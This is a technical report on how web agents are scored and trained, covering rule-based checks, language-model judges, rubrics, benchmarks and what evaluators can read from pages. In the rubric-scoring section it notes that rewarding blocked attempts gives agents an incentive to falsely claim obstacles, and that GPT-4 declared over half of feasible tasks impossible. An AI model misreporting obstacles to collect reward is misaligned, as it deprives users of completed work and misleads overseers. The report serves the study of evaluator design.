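# Learned evaluators and reward models for training web agents

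## Web agents, web pages and the evaluators that score them

A web agent is a language model that operates a browser. Given an instruction in ordinary language, it reads pages, clicks and types until it gives an answer or finishes the task. One way to train an agent is to let it attempt tasks and then make the successful behaviour more likely. This requires judging which attempts succeeded, and an automatic system that does so is called an evaluator. Some evaluators are short programs that look up a value in a website's database. Others are language models that read the record of an attempt and return a score, written reasons, or both.

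A language model's reliability in this role also depends on whether the page's elements have defined meanings (for example, something that looks like a button is one and is marked as one in the page's code) and whether anyone has defined what counts as finishing the task. Both factors matter even when a task involves only one item on one page.

### The loop

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes the agent's work as a loop. At step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ based on the instruction, the current observation $o_t$ (what the browser shows) and the history of earlier observations and actions. The website then moves from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, and the agent receives the next observation. The agent can click, hover, type, press keys, scroll, handle tabs or go to an address. The loop ends when the agent declares itself finished or reaches its step limit. The policy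 is the model that chooses each action, and it is what training adjusts. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, including the pages, actions and final answer.

Suppose a web agent is given this instruction, which we'll call the cable task: "Put the cheapest black USB-C cable of at least 2 m into the cart, and nothing else." A competent attempt might take eight or nine steps, including searching, filtering by colour, sorting by price, skipping the 1.8 m cable at the top of the list, opening the right product, adding it to the cart and checking the cart. Unless products tie on price, the task has only one correct result on any given day, but there are many ways to get it nearly right.

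### One page in three forms

Here is an invented fragment of a shop's results page as HTML, the markup text that a website sends to the browser:

```html
<h1>USB-C cables</h1>
<div class="item" data-sku="8841">
  <a href="/p/8841">Braided USB-C cable, black, 2 m</a>
  <span class="price">$7.49</span>
  <button class="btn add">Add to Cart</button>
</div>
<a href="/cart" aria-label="Cart, 0 items"><svg>...</svg></a>
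```

From this text the browser builds the Document Object Model, or DOM, a tree of every element on the page, which the page's scripts can go on changing after it loads. The browser also derives a shorter tree from the DOM, the accessibility tree, which exists so that screen readers and similar tools can work. For the same fragment it looks roughly like this:

```
heading "USB-C cables"
[31] link "Braided USB-C cable, black, 2 m"
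     text "$7.49"
[34] button "Add to Cart"
[36] link "Cart, 0 items"
```

Zhou and colleagues define the accessibility tree as the part of the DOM that is relevant and useful for displaying the page's contents, with a role (link, button), a text and properties for each element. The tree here omits the class names and the stock number, and on a real page it may also omit information that an evaluator needs. The WebArena software adds the numbers in brackets as identifiers. An agent can issue `click [34]`, so it chooses where to click from a list.

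As a screenshot, the fragment is a grid of coloured pixels. It shows a large heading, a line of blue text under it, a price, an orange rectangle containing the words "Add to Cart", and a small trolley icon with a zero beside it. A model has to infer from the orange rectangle's appearance that it is a button, whereas the HTML and the tree both contain the word `button`. The page's interface semantics are what a control is, what it does and what has changed after its use. The three forms differ greatly in how much of this they make explicit.

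Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind2Web*, counted an average of 1,135 elements per page on real websites, compared with 28 on an older set of test pages. The raw HTML of such pages was too large for the language models of the time, so the team used a small model to pick out candidate elements for the large one.

Even the full DOM is only the browser's copy of the page. The shop's order database, stock records and cart record are on a server that the agent can't access. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate graphical interfaces, counts application memory, network state, files and databases as part of the true state, and treats a screenshot or a tree as partial evidence about it. This setting is formally called a partially observable Markov decision process. In the cable task, a script may change the cart counter to 1 although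 the server has rejected the request, or the shop may add a two-year warranty that appears only on the cart page. A policy therefore does better to use its whole history, rather than just the current page, and to check the cart page. An evaluator that reads only what the agent read can miss the same errors. Access to the database would solve this, but only the site's operator can grant it.

### What returns the score

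A rule-based check is a program that compares something concrete with an expected value. For the cable task, on a shop that the developers host, it could query the cart table and check for exactly one row, with item 8841 and quantity 1. Most of WebArena's checks work like this. Where the task is a question, the program tests whether the agent's answer equals or contains the reference answer. Where the task changes something, the program first fetches the relevant content, through a database query, a call to the site's own interface or a script on the page, and then looks for required keywords. For example, one task is to post on a forum asking whether one needs a car in New York. The check finds the newest post and tests whether its address matches the right subforum and its body contains the key phrase. Some checks also use a model. Where an answer can take many forms ("2h58min", "2 hour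 58 minutes"), WebArena's check passes the agent's answer and the reference answer to GPT-4 and asks whether they mean the same.

A judge is a general language model that is prompted, but not specifically trained, to evaluate an agent's work. It receives the instruction and some portion of the trajectory and returns a verdict, usually after some written reasoning. A reward model does the same task but has been trained for it. The literature uses these terms loosely. For example, *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier systems into "rule-based", "prompted judge" and "trained judge", and its "trained judge" is what this report calls a reward model.

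Any of these evaluators can give an outcome reward, which is one score for the whole trajectory based on whether it reached the goal, or a process reward, which scores each step or subgoal. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, use one notation for both, in which the evaluator returns a number $r_i$ for every step. For outcome scoring, every $r_i$ is 0 except the last, which is 1 if the attempt succeeded. For step scoring, $r_i$ is 1 if the action completes the task, some $p \ge 0$ if it makes progress, and negative if it contributes nothing.

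In the cable task, an agent might search, filter and sort correctly but then add the 1.8 m cable, which is the wrong one. Its outcome reward is 0, the same as if it had only browsed the shop's blog. A process reward would credit the early steps and penalise the last. *WEB-SHEPHERD* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) gives a further reason for scoring steps, which applies when the agent is in use. The agent cannot book eight non-refundable flights and let an evaluator pick the best, so the evaluator must score each action before the agent takes it. The drawback is that a person or model must decide what counts as progress, because the order database doesn't record it.

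### Three ways to train on it

The simplest way to train a policy with an evaluator is to have the policy attempt many tasks, discard the attempts the evaluator marks as failures, and fine-tune the policy to reproduce the actions in the rest. Pan and colleagues used this method, called filtered behaviour cloning, for an agent on Apple's iOS, where they had no demonstrations to train on, and report a relative improvement of around 75%. The policy copies false positives (failures that the evaluator scored as successes) as faithfully as real successes. For this reason, *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), a test of evaluators against expert labels, compares them mainly by precision, the share of attempts marked successful that really were.

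Learning from pairs also uses the failures. Developers pair a preferred trajectory, or a preferred single action, with a rejected one. Training, usually by direct preference optimisation (DPO), then raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. Both probabilities are measured against a frozen copy of the starting model to keep the policy from drifting too far from it. Only the order within a pair matters, so the evaluator does damage if it ranks the 1.8 m cable above the 2 m cable, but not if all its scores are somewhat high.

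In reinforcement learning the policy attempts tasks, receives scores, changes, and attempts tasks again with its changed behaviour. A common algorithm for this is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's score $R_i$ counts only relative to the average of its own group of $G$ attempts:

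$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those in attempts with a negative $A_i$ less likely.

With four attempts at the cable task and one success, the success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four fail or all four succeed, every score equals the average and the group provides no training signal. GRPO is attractive because it does without the second model that the older algorithm it modifies, proximal policy optimisation, needs to estimate the expected score. That model is typically about as large as the policy. In the version that Yang and colleagues use, one $A_i$ applies to the tokens of every turn in the attempt. This is a drawback for web agents because a good search query in a failed attempt gets the same −0.58 as choosing the wrong cable. GRPO can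 instead use process rewards, giving each token the sum of the normalised rewards for the current and later steps, but this helps only if the step scores are right.

### The benchmarks

Four collections of tasks come up again and again in work on evaluators.

| Benchmark | Websites | Tasks | What scores an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Self-hosted: shop, forum, code hosting, store administration, map | 812 | Programs that check answers, addresses and databases |
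| WebArena-Lite | The same | 165 | The same kind of programs, some of them repaired |
| Mind2Web | Snapshots of 137 real sites | 2,350 | Comparison with recorded human actions |
| Online-Mind2Web | 136 live sites | 300 | People, or a judge |

WebArena's sites run in containers that developers can reset, so every attempt starts from the same state. *VisualAgentBench* (2024) produced WebArena-Lite by selecting representative tasks, dropping those that span several sites, and manually fixing implausible success conditions in 30 tasks. The paper also supplied 1,186 training samples.

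For Mind2Web, Deng and colleagues hired people to propose tasks and demonstrate them on real sites, and saved the pages along the way. Models are scored on predicting the person's next action. They cannot explore, and an equally good route that the person did not take counts as wrong. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites and takes some of its tasks from Mind2Web. When the researchers sampled 650 of the original tasks about two years after publication, 47% were invalid or had outdated reference trajectories.

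### Why developers wanted learned evaluators

Scoring was straightforward in the earliest work because the researchers built the pages and the rewards together. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi, Karpathy and colleagues had agents complete web tasks through low-level keyboard and mouse actions. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018) extended their small test pages into MiniWoB++, where most tasks return +1 or −1 at the end. In 2023, WebArena introduced realistic self-hosted sites with hand-written checks. Prompted judges followed in 2024, and Pan and colleagues were among the first to train agents on the judges' verdicts. Reward models trained to score single steps followed in 2025 with Web-Shepherd. Kim and colleagues' claim that Web-Shepherd is the first reward model trained for web trajectories seems safest for single steps, because they also cite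 earlier work that trained models to score whole attempts, as the system WebRL does.

The field moved away from fixed checks mostly because of the live web, where a real shop does not give outsiders access to its cart database and its pages change. Researchers have tried to keep fixed checks anyway, but these cover fewer tasks. According to Xue and colleagues, the benchmark AssistantBench admits only questions whose answer never changes. Mind2Web-Live, which tests whether the agent passed through certain addresses or elements, has only around 100 tasks, and site updates still cause problems for it. The cable task fits neither design well because it has no answer string and the cheapest cable can change with the next sale.

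Hand-written checks are also slow to produce and often wrong. For WebArena, three of the researchers wrote the checking programs for every task that was not a plain question, and annotation required carrying out each task in full. Of the 165 tasks in WebArena-Lite, 30 (18%) needed their conditions repaired. Errors remained after the repair. In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), human review raised the measured success rates of agents running on GPT-5.5 by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points, or 9 to 14 tasks.

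People can read and judge the trajectories themselves for a benchmark of 300 tasks, but training requires too many verdicts for that to be practical. Yang and colleagues trained on about 2,200 live-web tasks, and a typical run needed 43,200 verdicts. They first used GPT-4.1 as the judge, at roughly $545 a run, and then trained a smaller judge of their own to avoid that cost.

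## Writing success criteria that can be checked

A success criterion is a condition that must hold for a task to count as done, and someone has to write it before an evaluator can apply it. The easiest criteria to write are those a program can test by comparing two values.

### Comparing answers, addresses and database entries

WebArena, by Zhou and colleagues, has two text comparisons, exact match and must-include. Under exact match, the answer to a question about which customer has the most cancellations must be "Samantha Jones" and nothing else. Under must-include, an answer to a request for a customer's name and email address passes if it contains both, whatever the wording. For tasks that end on a particular page, a program compares the browser's address with the expected one, including any filter in the address. Some tasks are impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop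 does not publish, and their expected answer is "N/A".

These programs cost almost nothing to run and return the same verdict every time, but string matching only approximates what the user wanted. Exact match can reject a correct answer such as "The customer is Samantha Jones", while must-include can accept a wrong one. The check for the forum task described earlier looks for the words "a car in NYC", so it would accept a post reading "I sold a car in NYC", which isn't a question. *Surfer 2* (2025), a paper on a computer-use agent, counts 176 must-include tasks in WebArena and only 45 exact-match tasks. The Surfer 2 team replaced the string comparison with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges and corrected the labels of 71 tasks by hand.

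Some of these problems have simpler fixes. The checking programs in *TimeWarp* (2026), another web benchmark, ignore differences in case, accents, spacing and punctuation at the edges of an answer, and they match whole words, so that "10" does not match inside "100". Separate functions handle numbers, lists and words that must not appear. These programs cover 229 of the benchmark's 231 goals, and their verdicts agreed with those of a GPT-5.1 judge 99.87% of the time. Both evaluators are automatic, so this figure does not measure agreement with people, but it suggests that careful string checks work well when the questions have short, definite answers.

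A check can also compare something other than text. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), WebArena Verified is a repaired release of the benchmark with deterministic evaluators and audited tasks and reference answers. One of these evaluators, according to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), inspects network events, the requests that the browser sends to the site as the agent clicks buttons and submits forms. For the cable task, it could look for the request that adds item 8841 to the cart. This assumes that the agent works through the browser in the usual way. Not all of the new evaluators were compatible with Baya, an agent tested in the second paper, so the researchers kept WebArena's older checks on answers and site state for many tasks.

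### How often the programs reject a success

The October 2026 audit *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* measured how many successes WebArena's programs miss. GPT-5.5 attempted all 165 tasks once in each of four settings. In every setting, a model compared the result of each action with what the agent had intended and updated the agent's notes on facts, progress and obstacles. Two of the settings added a guide with hints on navigation routes and required fields. The step limit was 15 or 25.

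The original program scored every run, and reviewers then checked the runs it had failed. They gave most weight to the state of the website, then to screenshots, the execution record and the final answer. They could use the agent's notes to find evidence but not to override it. They changed a failure to a success only when the evidence showed that the agent had done what the task required.

| Setting | Successes according to the program | Successes after review | Recovered |
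|---|---|---|---|
| Notes, 15 steps | 49 (29.70%) | 58 (35.15%) | 9 (5.45 points) |
| Notes and guide, 15 steps | 49 (29.70%) | 61 (36.97%) | 12 (7.27 points) |
| Notes, 25 steps | 43 (26.06%) | 57 (34.55%) | 14 (8.49 points) |
| Notes and guide, 25 steps | 51 (30.91%) | 63 (38.18%) | 12 (7.27 points) |

The reviewers recovered 47 successes, which is one in ten of the 468 runs that the program had failed. The errors also distort comparisons. At 15 steps, the program reports a tie between the agent with the guide and the agent without it, whereas the reviewers count 61 successes against 58. (That gap is too small to show that the guide helped, with p = 0.549.)

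Common causes were correct answers in a format that the program did not accept, changes to the site that the final rule missed, and valid results followed by a stop or answer action that the software could not process. Reviewers accepted, for example, harmless extra words and lists in a different order when the task did not specify an order. In one run, the agent had to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. It found the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, by the fourth step, but then issued its final action in invalid formats, so the run was recorded as an execution error. Reviewers still failed agents that came close but did not finish the task, such as one that entered the right dates for a sales report but never ran the report.

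The audit's main limit is that people reviewed only the runs that the program had scored as failures, so it measures false negatives (successes scored as failures) but not false positives. If the program also accepted wrong answers, which loose must-include checks make likely, the true success rates could be lower than the corrected ones. This matters a lot for training, because filtered behaviour cloning trains the agent to imitate every false positive.

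*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) has the same gap, since it audits only failure verdicts, 150 of them from five benchmarks. Of the 23 WebArena verdicts, 5 were wrong, each because string matching had rejected a correct answer. In one case, the agent had correctly listed which five of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. Five out of 23 is 22%, but with so few runs the 95% interval is about 10% to 42%, so the result is compatible with the one in ten from the WebArena-Lite audit.

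The same study found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, whose programs check records and fields in the business software ServiceNow. A sample of 24 can't rule out an error rate of one in ten. Still, the contrast with WebArena makes sense, because a ServiceNow field has a defined meaning and a limited range of values, which makes it easier to check than a sentence written by an agent, which can be right in many ways. Dong and colleagues recommend that a checker test exactly what the task statement declares, and that developers try it on both correct and incorrect attempts before relying on it.

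### Rules for writing a rubric

When no such program can work, as with the cable task on a live shop, a developer can write a rubric (a list of success criteria with points) and have a language model check each criterion against the trajectory. For hundreds or thousands of tasks, a language model usually has to write the rubrics too.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this goes wrong. The team, from Microsoft Research and Browserbase, built a judge for web tasks called the Universal Verifier. They attribute roughly half of its improvement in agreement with human labels to better rubrics, although they call the evidence for this anecdotal.

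In early versions, a single call to the language model both wrote the rubric and scored the attempt. Because the model had the trajectory in its input, it tended to write lenient criteria that the agent had already met. In the final version, the model writes the criteria from the task alone, before it receives the trajectory. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), which cites this work, uses the same order when selecting trajectories for training.

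The rubric must not contain requirements that the user never stated and the task doesn't need. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite and find songs by the performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. A good attempt earned 5 points out of 9 and failed. Without the three invented criteria, it earned 5 out of 6 and passed.

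An agent should also not lose points twice for one error, because that would make a single slip look like general incompetence. For example, one task was to list the members of two boy bands and find the net worth of the member with the longest last name. The agent chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, then correctly looked up Timberlake's net worth. It lost points for the choice but not for the lookup, because the verifier grades each criterion on whether the action was reasonable given what the agent had at that step.

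Some criteria apply only if certain facts hold. One task asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi on certain dates, or for a statement that no such flight exists. The rubric had 2 points for running the search, 7 for establishing whether direct flights existed, and 4 for the seat price, which was marked as conditional. There were direct flights, and the agent scored 10 out of 13. If there had been none, the verifier would have dropped the price criterion from both the points earned and the points available, and a correct report would have scored 9 out of 9.

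The verifier also separates failures outside the agent's control from failures within it. The agent loses no points in the process score for CAPTCHAs, login walls for which it has no password, sold-out products or closed businesses. It does lose points for choosing the wrong product, faulty reasoning, claims without evidence, skipping an available filter, or giving up after one failed attempt.

No rubric can list in advance everything an agent might do unasked, so the Universal Verifier makes a separate pass over the trajectory to look for side effects. In one case, the user wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor at two shops, and the agent put the sensor in a cart, an action the original rubric didn't cover.

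### Scoring the cable task

The Universal Verifier returns two results. The process score measures how well the agent carried out the work, on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$r_{\text{proc}} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points earned}_i}{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \text{points available}_i}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of criteria that apply, excluding any conditional criterion whose condition did not hold. The outcome is a separate yes-or-no judgment of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and the verifier does not calculate it from the points.

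Suppose the rubric for the cable task gives 4 points for the right colour and length, 3 for the cheapest such cable, and 3 for having one unit in the cart.

| Attempt | Colour and length (4) | Cheapest (3) | One unit in cart (3) | Process score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cable in the cart | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | Success |
| Black 2 m cable, but not the cheapest | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0.7 | Failure |
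| Cheapest black cable, but 1.8 m long | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0.6 | Failure |
| Right cable found, then a login wall, which the agent reports | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1.0 | Failure |
| Right cable, plus a warranty | 4 | 3 | 3 | Below 1.0 | Failure |

The agent that chose the 1.8 m cable overlooked the length but compared prices properly, so it keeps the 3 points for price. If the rubric counted the error twice, it would get 0.3. (A real scorer might also give it part of the 4 points for the colour.)

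In the warranty case, the side-effect pass lowers the process score according to how serious the effect is. If it added a 2-point criterion and the agent earned neither point, the score would be 10 out of 12, or 0.83. Rosset and colleagues count a process score of 0.8 or more as a success when they need a yes-or-no result, so this attempt would succeed on process and fail on outcome. That seems right, since the agent did nearly everything well but left the user with a warranty to remove.

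The two results differ most at the login wall, where the agent has done everything it could but the user has no cable in the cart. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, and *MyPCBench* (2026), a desktop benchmark, instead instruct the judge model to fail a criterion if a CAPTCHA or denied access prevented the agent from meeting it. Under that rule, the login-wall attempt would score 0.7, the same as putting the wrong cable in the cart. This is reasonable for measuring what users get but misleading as feedback on the agent's choices.

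Giving full credit for blocked attempts gives agents an incentive to claim they were blocked. Zhou and colleagues saw a similar problem without any training. When their prompt told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. The verifier therefore has to establish from the screenshots that the blocker existed and that the agent made a real effort. Judges can disagree about the effort because the Universal Verifier's rules give full credit to an agent that reports a blocker and tries no alternative, but also penalise giving up after a single failed attempt.

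Points can also hide how much one criterion matters. In the table, an agent that puts a useless cable in the cart still gets 0.6. To address this, *CAP* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that span several sites, arranges criteria in a tree and marks some as critical. Failing a critical criterion sets the score of the whole branch to zero, while failing any other removes only part of it. If colour and length were critical here, the 1.8 m cable would score 0. But in CAP a language model decides which criteria are critical, so an error at that stage can remove the credit for a mostly correct attempt.

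### Splitting a task into facts

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) uses pass-or-fail checks instead of points. Its training collection has 292,092 tasks on 127,645 websites. GPT-4o broke each task into facts, each a single thing to verify, and sorted the facts into groups. For the cable task, one group might cover the cable (it is USB-C, black, at least 2 m long and the cheapest of its kind) and another the cart (it contains the cable and nothing else). A judge checks each fact separately against selected screenshots, then checks once whether the screenshots support every claim in the agent's final answer. The agent gets a reward only if every check passes.

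Most attempts in the table above would therefore receive 0, so the score would not distinguish the wrong cable from the login wall. The warranty attempt would fail because the instruction includes "and nothing else". If the user had left those words out, no fact would cover the warranty, and WebGym's rubric doesn't include a search for side effects like the Universal Verifier's.

GPT-4o can also use the groups to write easier tasks. The original task must have at least two groups, and each new task uses only some of them, including at least one with three or more facts. The cable task would yield one new task, to find the cheapest black USB-C cable of at least 2 m without buying it. A task about piano concerts, with groups of two, three and four facts, yields five. The new tasks need no separate design of criteria because they reuse the original's facts, but any mistakes in those facts carry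 over.

WebGym's instructions for writing facts also guard against invented requirements. If a user asks for "contact details", the model must not turn this into a phone number, an email address and a postal address. If the user wants a vegetarian lunch "such as chickpea salad", the salad is only an example. A question about how to set up a watch needs a single fact for the instructions, not one for each step. But the prompt's own worked example doesn't follow this rule strictly. For a task to find the full list of exhibitions at a museum, the sample answer includes separate facts requiring current and upcoming exhibitions, which the task doesn't mention.

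Alternatives are harder to express as facts. WebGym's prompt turns "X or Y" into one fact that either option satisfies, which works when the user has no preference. But for "buy organic blueberries, or if unavailable, buy non-organic", that fact could credit an agent that bought non-organic berries while organic ones were in stock. A conditional criterion would preserve the user's preference by accepting non-organic berries only if organic ones were unavailable.

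A judge that checks facts one by one can also lose track of which object they describe. It is instructed to check whether the screenshots contain evidence for each fact. A results page that lists the right cable contains evidence of a black cable, a 2 m length and the lowest price, even if the agent then puts a different product in the cart. Wording such as "the cable in the cart is black" would prevent this error, but the rubric writer has to notice the problem first.

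Rubrics of explicit facts seem to help judges overall. Bai and colleagues compared verdicts with human labels on 80 trajectories, and rubrics improved accuracy and precision for all three judge models. In one case, the user wanted to know which food groups a diet excludes and why. A judge with only the task description accepted an answer that listed the food groups and gave some general reasons. With the rubric, it rejected the answer for not giving a reason for each food group, as a person had. However, rubrics also made GPT-4o, the judge used in WebGym, reject more successful trajectories, because some of the rubrics were too strict. Bai and colleagues accept this for training, where they would rather lose some good attempts than reward bad ones.

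### When the user names a website

A criterion can be clear enough to check and still be open to dispute. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a table through the restaurant site Resy, and the agent books the same table through its competitor OpenTable. Rosset and colleagues judge this example by what they call primary intent. The user wanted a table, so the outcome is a success unless the user indicated that the site mattered. But their list of agent errors includes "platform non-compliance", which covers silently switching to another source, so the same booking can count as a success and still contain an error.

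WebGym's rubrics can be stricter. For a request to find a highly rated mover in Honolulu on Yelp, one of the facts the rubric requires is that the information comes from Yelp. An agent that found the same mover elsewhere would get no reward. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, takes the opposite position for desktop tasks. Its judge accepts a result reached through a different application from the one named in the rubric if the trajectory shows the same end state. Dong and colleagues object to this kind of leniency when the task prescribes the method, because the agent then gets credit for an ability it did not show.

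The user may have named Resy because it was the first site that came to mind, or because they had a voucher or wanted its cancellation policy. A criterion that accepts other sites could teach a policy to abandon the named site whenever another is easier to use, while one that requires the named site could teach it to return with nothing when that site is down. The instruction alone doesn't show which outcome the user would mind more.

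Smaller details raise similar questions. Rosset and colleagues assume that users accept $5.95 being rounded to $6, but they leave open whether someone who asks where NeurIPS 2025 takes place also needs to be told about its secondary venue in Mexico City. Such choices can change many labels. An expert applied Rosset and colleagues' outcome rules to 30 attempts that AgentRewardBench's annotators had marked as successful, and relabeled 8 of them as failures.

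For a small benchmark, developers can specify in the instruction whether a named website is required, by writing "book through Resy only" or "use Resy or a similar site". In a collection the size of WebGym, GPT-4o writes the criteria, so whether the website is required depends on how GPT-4o interprets each task.

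## Choosing what the evaluator reads from the page

A criterion such as "the cart contains one black USB-C cable and nothing else" is useful only if the evaluator can find evidence for it. On a live shopping site, the evaluator can't query the database, so the evidence has to come from the accessibility tree, the HTML, a screenshot or a combination of these. The same attempt can look successful in one source and be impossible to judge from another.

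### How a browser computes role, name and state

The browser builds the accessibility tree using rules published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the main standards body for the web. Many HTML elements have a built-in role, such as button for `<button>` and checkbox for `<input type="checkbox">`. Developers can also set a role with ARIA (Accessible Rich Internet Applications), a set of attributes meant for screen readers and other assistive software. A `<div>` is normally just a box, but `<div role="button">` appears in the tree as a button.

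To find an element's name, the browser tries several sources in order and stops at the first that yields text. It starts with `aria-labelledby`, which points to text elsewhere on the page, and then tries `aria-label`, which holds the text itself. It then checks ordinary HTML labels, such as the `<label>` of a form field or the alternative text of an image. For buttons and links, it next uses the text inside the element, so an `aria-label` replaces the visible text in the tree. Last, it tries the `title` attribute, which usually appears as a tooltip.

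States such as checked, expanded and disabled can also come from HTML or from ARIA. When someone ticks an ordinary HTML checkbox, the browser updates its state. With ARIA, the page's script must update the state, because ARIA attributes change the accessibility tree but not how the element behaves. If a script opens a menu without updating `aria-expanded`, the tree still lists the menu as closed.

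Here is a well-labelled button for the cable task, followed by its line in the tree:

```html
<button aria-label="Add to Cart, braided USB-C cable, black, 2 m">
  Add to Cart
</button>
```
```
[34] button "Add to Cart, braided USB-C cable, black, 2 m"
```

If the agent issues `click [34]`, an evaluator can conclude that the agent pressed the control for adding the right cable, but not that the cable is in the cart, since the server may have rejected the request. A change in the cart link from "Cart, 0 items" to "Cart, 1 item" would be good evidence that an item was added, and the cart page would be better evidence because it lists the product and quantity.

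Now suppose the shop builds the same control as a clickable box with an icon:

```html
<div class="btn add" onclick="add(8841)"><svg>...</svg></div>
```
```
[34] generic
```

Some software leaves elements without names out of the tree. From `click [34]`, the evaluator can conclude only that the agent clicked something. The click might have added the cable to the cart, saved it to a wish list or opened a larger picture. A change in the cart link's name would help the evaluator work out which of these happened. But if the cart is also an unlabelled icon, the tree may be identical whether or not the click worked.

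### What the tree leaves out or misstates

Some pages draw a seating plan or a sales chart as pixels on a `<canvas>` element. Unless the page's author adds a text equivalent, the tree contains one element for the whole drawing, so an evaluator that reads only the tree can't check whether the agent picked seat 14C.

The tree also contains little about layout and appearance. A line through $9.99 marks it as the old price, but the tree may list $9.99 and $7.49 without showing which is current. If a shop marks the selected colour only with a thicker border, the tree is the same whether the black or the white cable is selected. The tree may also list a button without showing that a banner covers it.

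Many results pages load more products only when the user scrolls. Until then, those products are missing from the tree, the HTML and the screenshot, so an evaluator can't establish that the chosen cable was the cheapest. Unloaded content also affects the scoring of single steps. Kim and colleagues found that one of the three most common errors in their reward model, Web-Shepherd, was misjudging what an action would lead to, for instance by giving a low score to a scroll that would have revealed information the agent needed. Capturing the page too soon after a click can also leave out information the evaluator needs, because the cart counter may not have changed yet.

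Labels can also contradict what the page displays or does. In the shop's HTML, the cart link has the attribute `aria-label="Cart, 0 items"`. If the script updates the visible number on the trolley but not the attribute, a person sees a 1 but the tree still has a 0. An evaluator that reads only the tree would score a success as a failure.

Element numbers can change when a page reloads, so number 34 may later belong to a different product. A log that records only `click [34]` is useless without the tree from that moment. It's safer to store the element's role and name with each action, though this works only if the element has a name.

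### How common these faults are

The WebAIM Million is a yearly automated test of the home pages of the top million websites. The latest edition found an average of 56.1 accessibility errors per page, up from 51 in 2025 (WebAIM, *Tolerating Inaccessibility*, 2026). It also found that 95.9% of the pages had at least one detectable failure to meet the W3C's accessibility guidelines, up from 94.8% (Ott, *This, Still Not for Everyone*, 2026). The web seems to have returned to where it was in 2024, when the figures were 56.8 errors and 95.9%, though Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) calls the latest change a clear reversal.

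The headline figure also exaggerates the problem for an evaluator that reads the tree. WebAIM (2025) counted 29.6 instances of low-contrast text per page, which is 58% of all the errors it detected that year, and grey text on a white background is perfectly legible in a tree. The faults that matter more here are still common:

- 55.5% of home pages had images without alternative text, and one in five images that served as links had none.
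- 48.2% had form fields without labels. Of all form fields, 34.2% lacked a proper label.
- 45.4% had links with no text, and 29.6% had buttons with no text.

Shopping sites had the most errors of any category, with an average of 71.2 per home page. Pages built with Magento, the shop software that WebArena uses, averaged 85.4.

HTTP Archive's *Accessibility* (2025) is broader, covering 17 million sites and some pages beyond the home page, and uses a different testing tool. Only 42% passed the test requiring drop-down menus to have a name, and 24% passed the equivalent test for input fields built with ARIA. The drop-down result matters for the cable task because a shop might well use a drop-down menu for the colour filter. Both surveys also miss many errors. HTTP Archive cites a comparison in which every popular testing tool detected less than half of the accessibility errors.

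Neither survey measures how often the fault affects a control that a task depends on. An empty button may be the arrow on a picture carousel, which an agent doesn't need to use to buy a cable. WebAIM's figures also describe home pages, whereas agents do much of their work on results pages, product pages and carts. Still, the figures show that an evaluator for live sites has to cope with missing names, even if it worked well on a tidy test site.

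### Tree, HTML, screenshot or a mixture

After the agent adds the cable, each form of the page contains different evidence that it did so, and each can mislead an evaluator in a different way.

| Input | Evidence that the click worked | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | The cart link's name changes to "Cart, 1 item" | The name is missing or out of date |
| Raw HTML | The same, plus stock numbers, class names and script calls | The code contains an "Added to cart" message that the page hasn't displayed |
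| Screenshot | The number on the trolley changes to 1 | The trolley is off screen, or the product name is cut off before "2 m" |
| Tree and screenshot | Both changes | The two disagree, and the input is longer |

Raw HTML is usually the longest input. WebAIM found that the average home page had 1,257 elements in February 2025, and the HTML includes each one's tags and attributes, along with any scripts in the page. The accessibility tree omits most of the boxes that exist only for layout. A screenshot's length in tokens (the units of text or image that a model processes) depends on its resolution and the model, not on how crowded the page is. But an ordinary screenshot shows only the part of the page visible in the window, so a long page may need several.

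Page length matters because an evaluator reads far more text than it writes. In the cost comparison by Kim and colleagues, an instance averaged 81,287 input tokens and 1,953 output tokens. Even if output tokens cost four times as much as input tokens, input would account for 91% of the cost. The input also includes the instruction and the checklist, so not all of it is page content. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to trim the page, but trimming can remove evidence the evaluator needs. For example, the tree of the shop's results page has no stock number, which might be the only difference between two cables with the same title.

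Each page an evaluator reads adds to the compute needed to judge a whole attempt, so the Universal Verifier selects screenshots for each criterion. Another option is to record only what changed. In OpenWebRL, software turns changes in the DOM into short messages for the agent. These messages take little compute to read, but a "Cart, 0 items" label that never changes produces no message.

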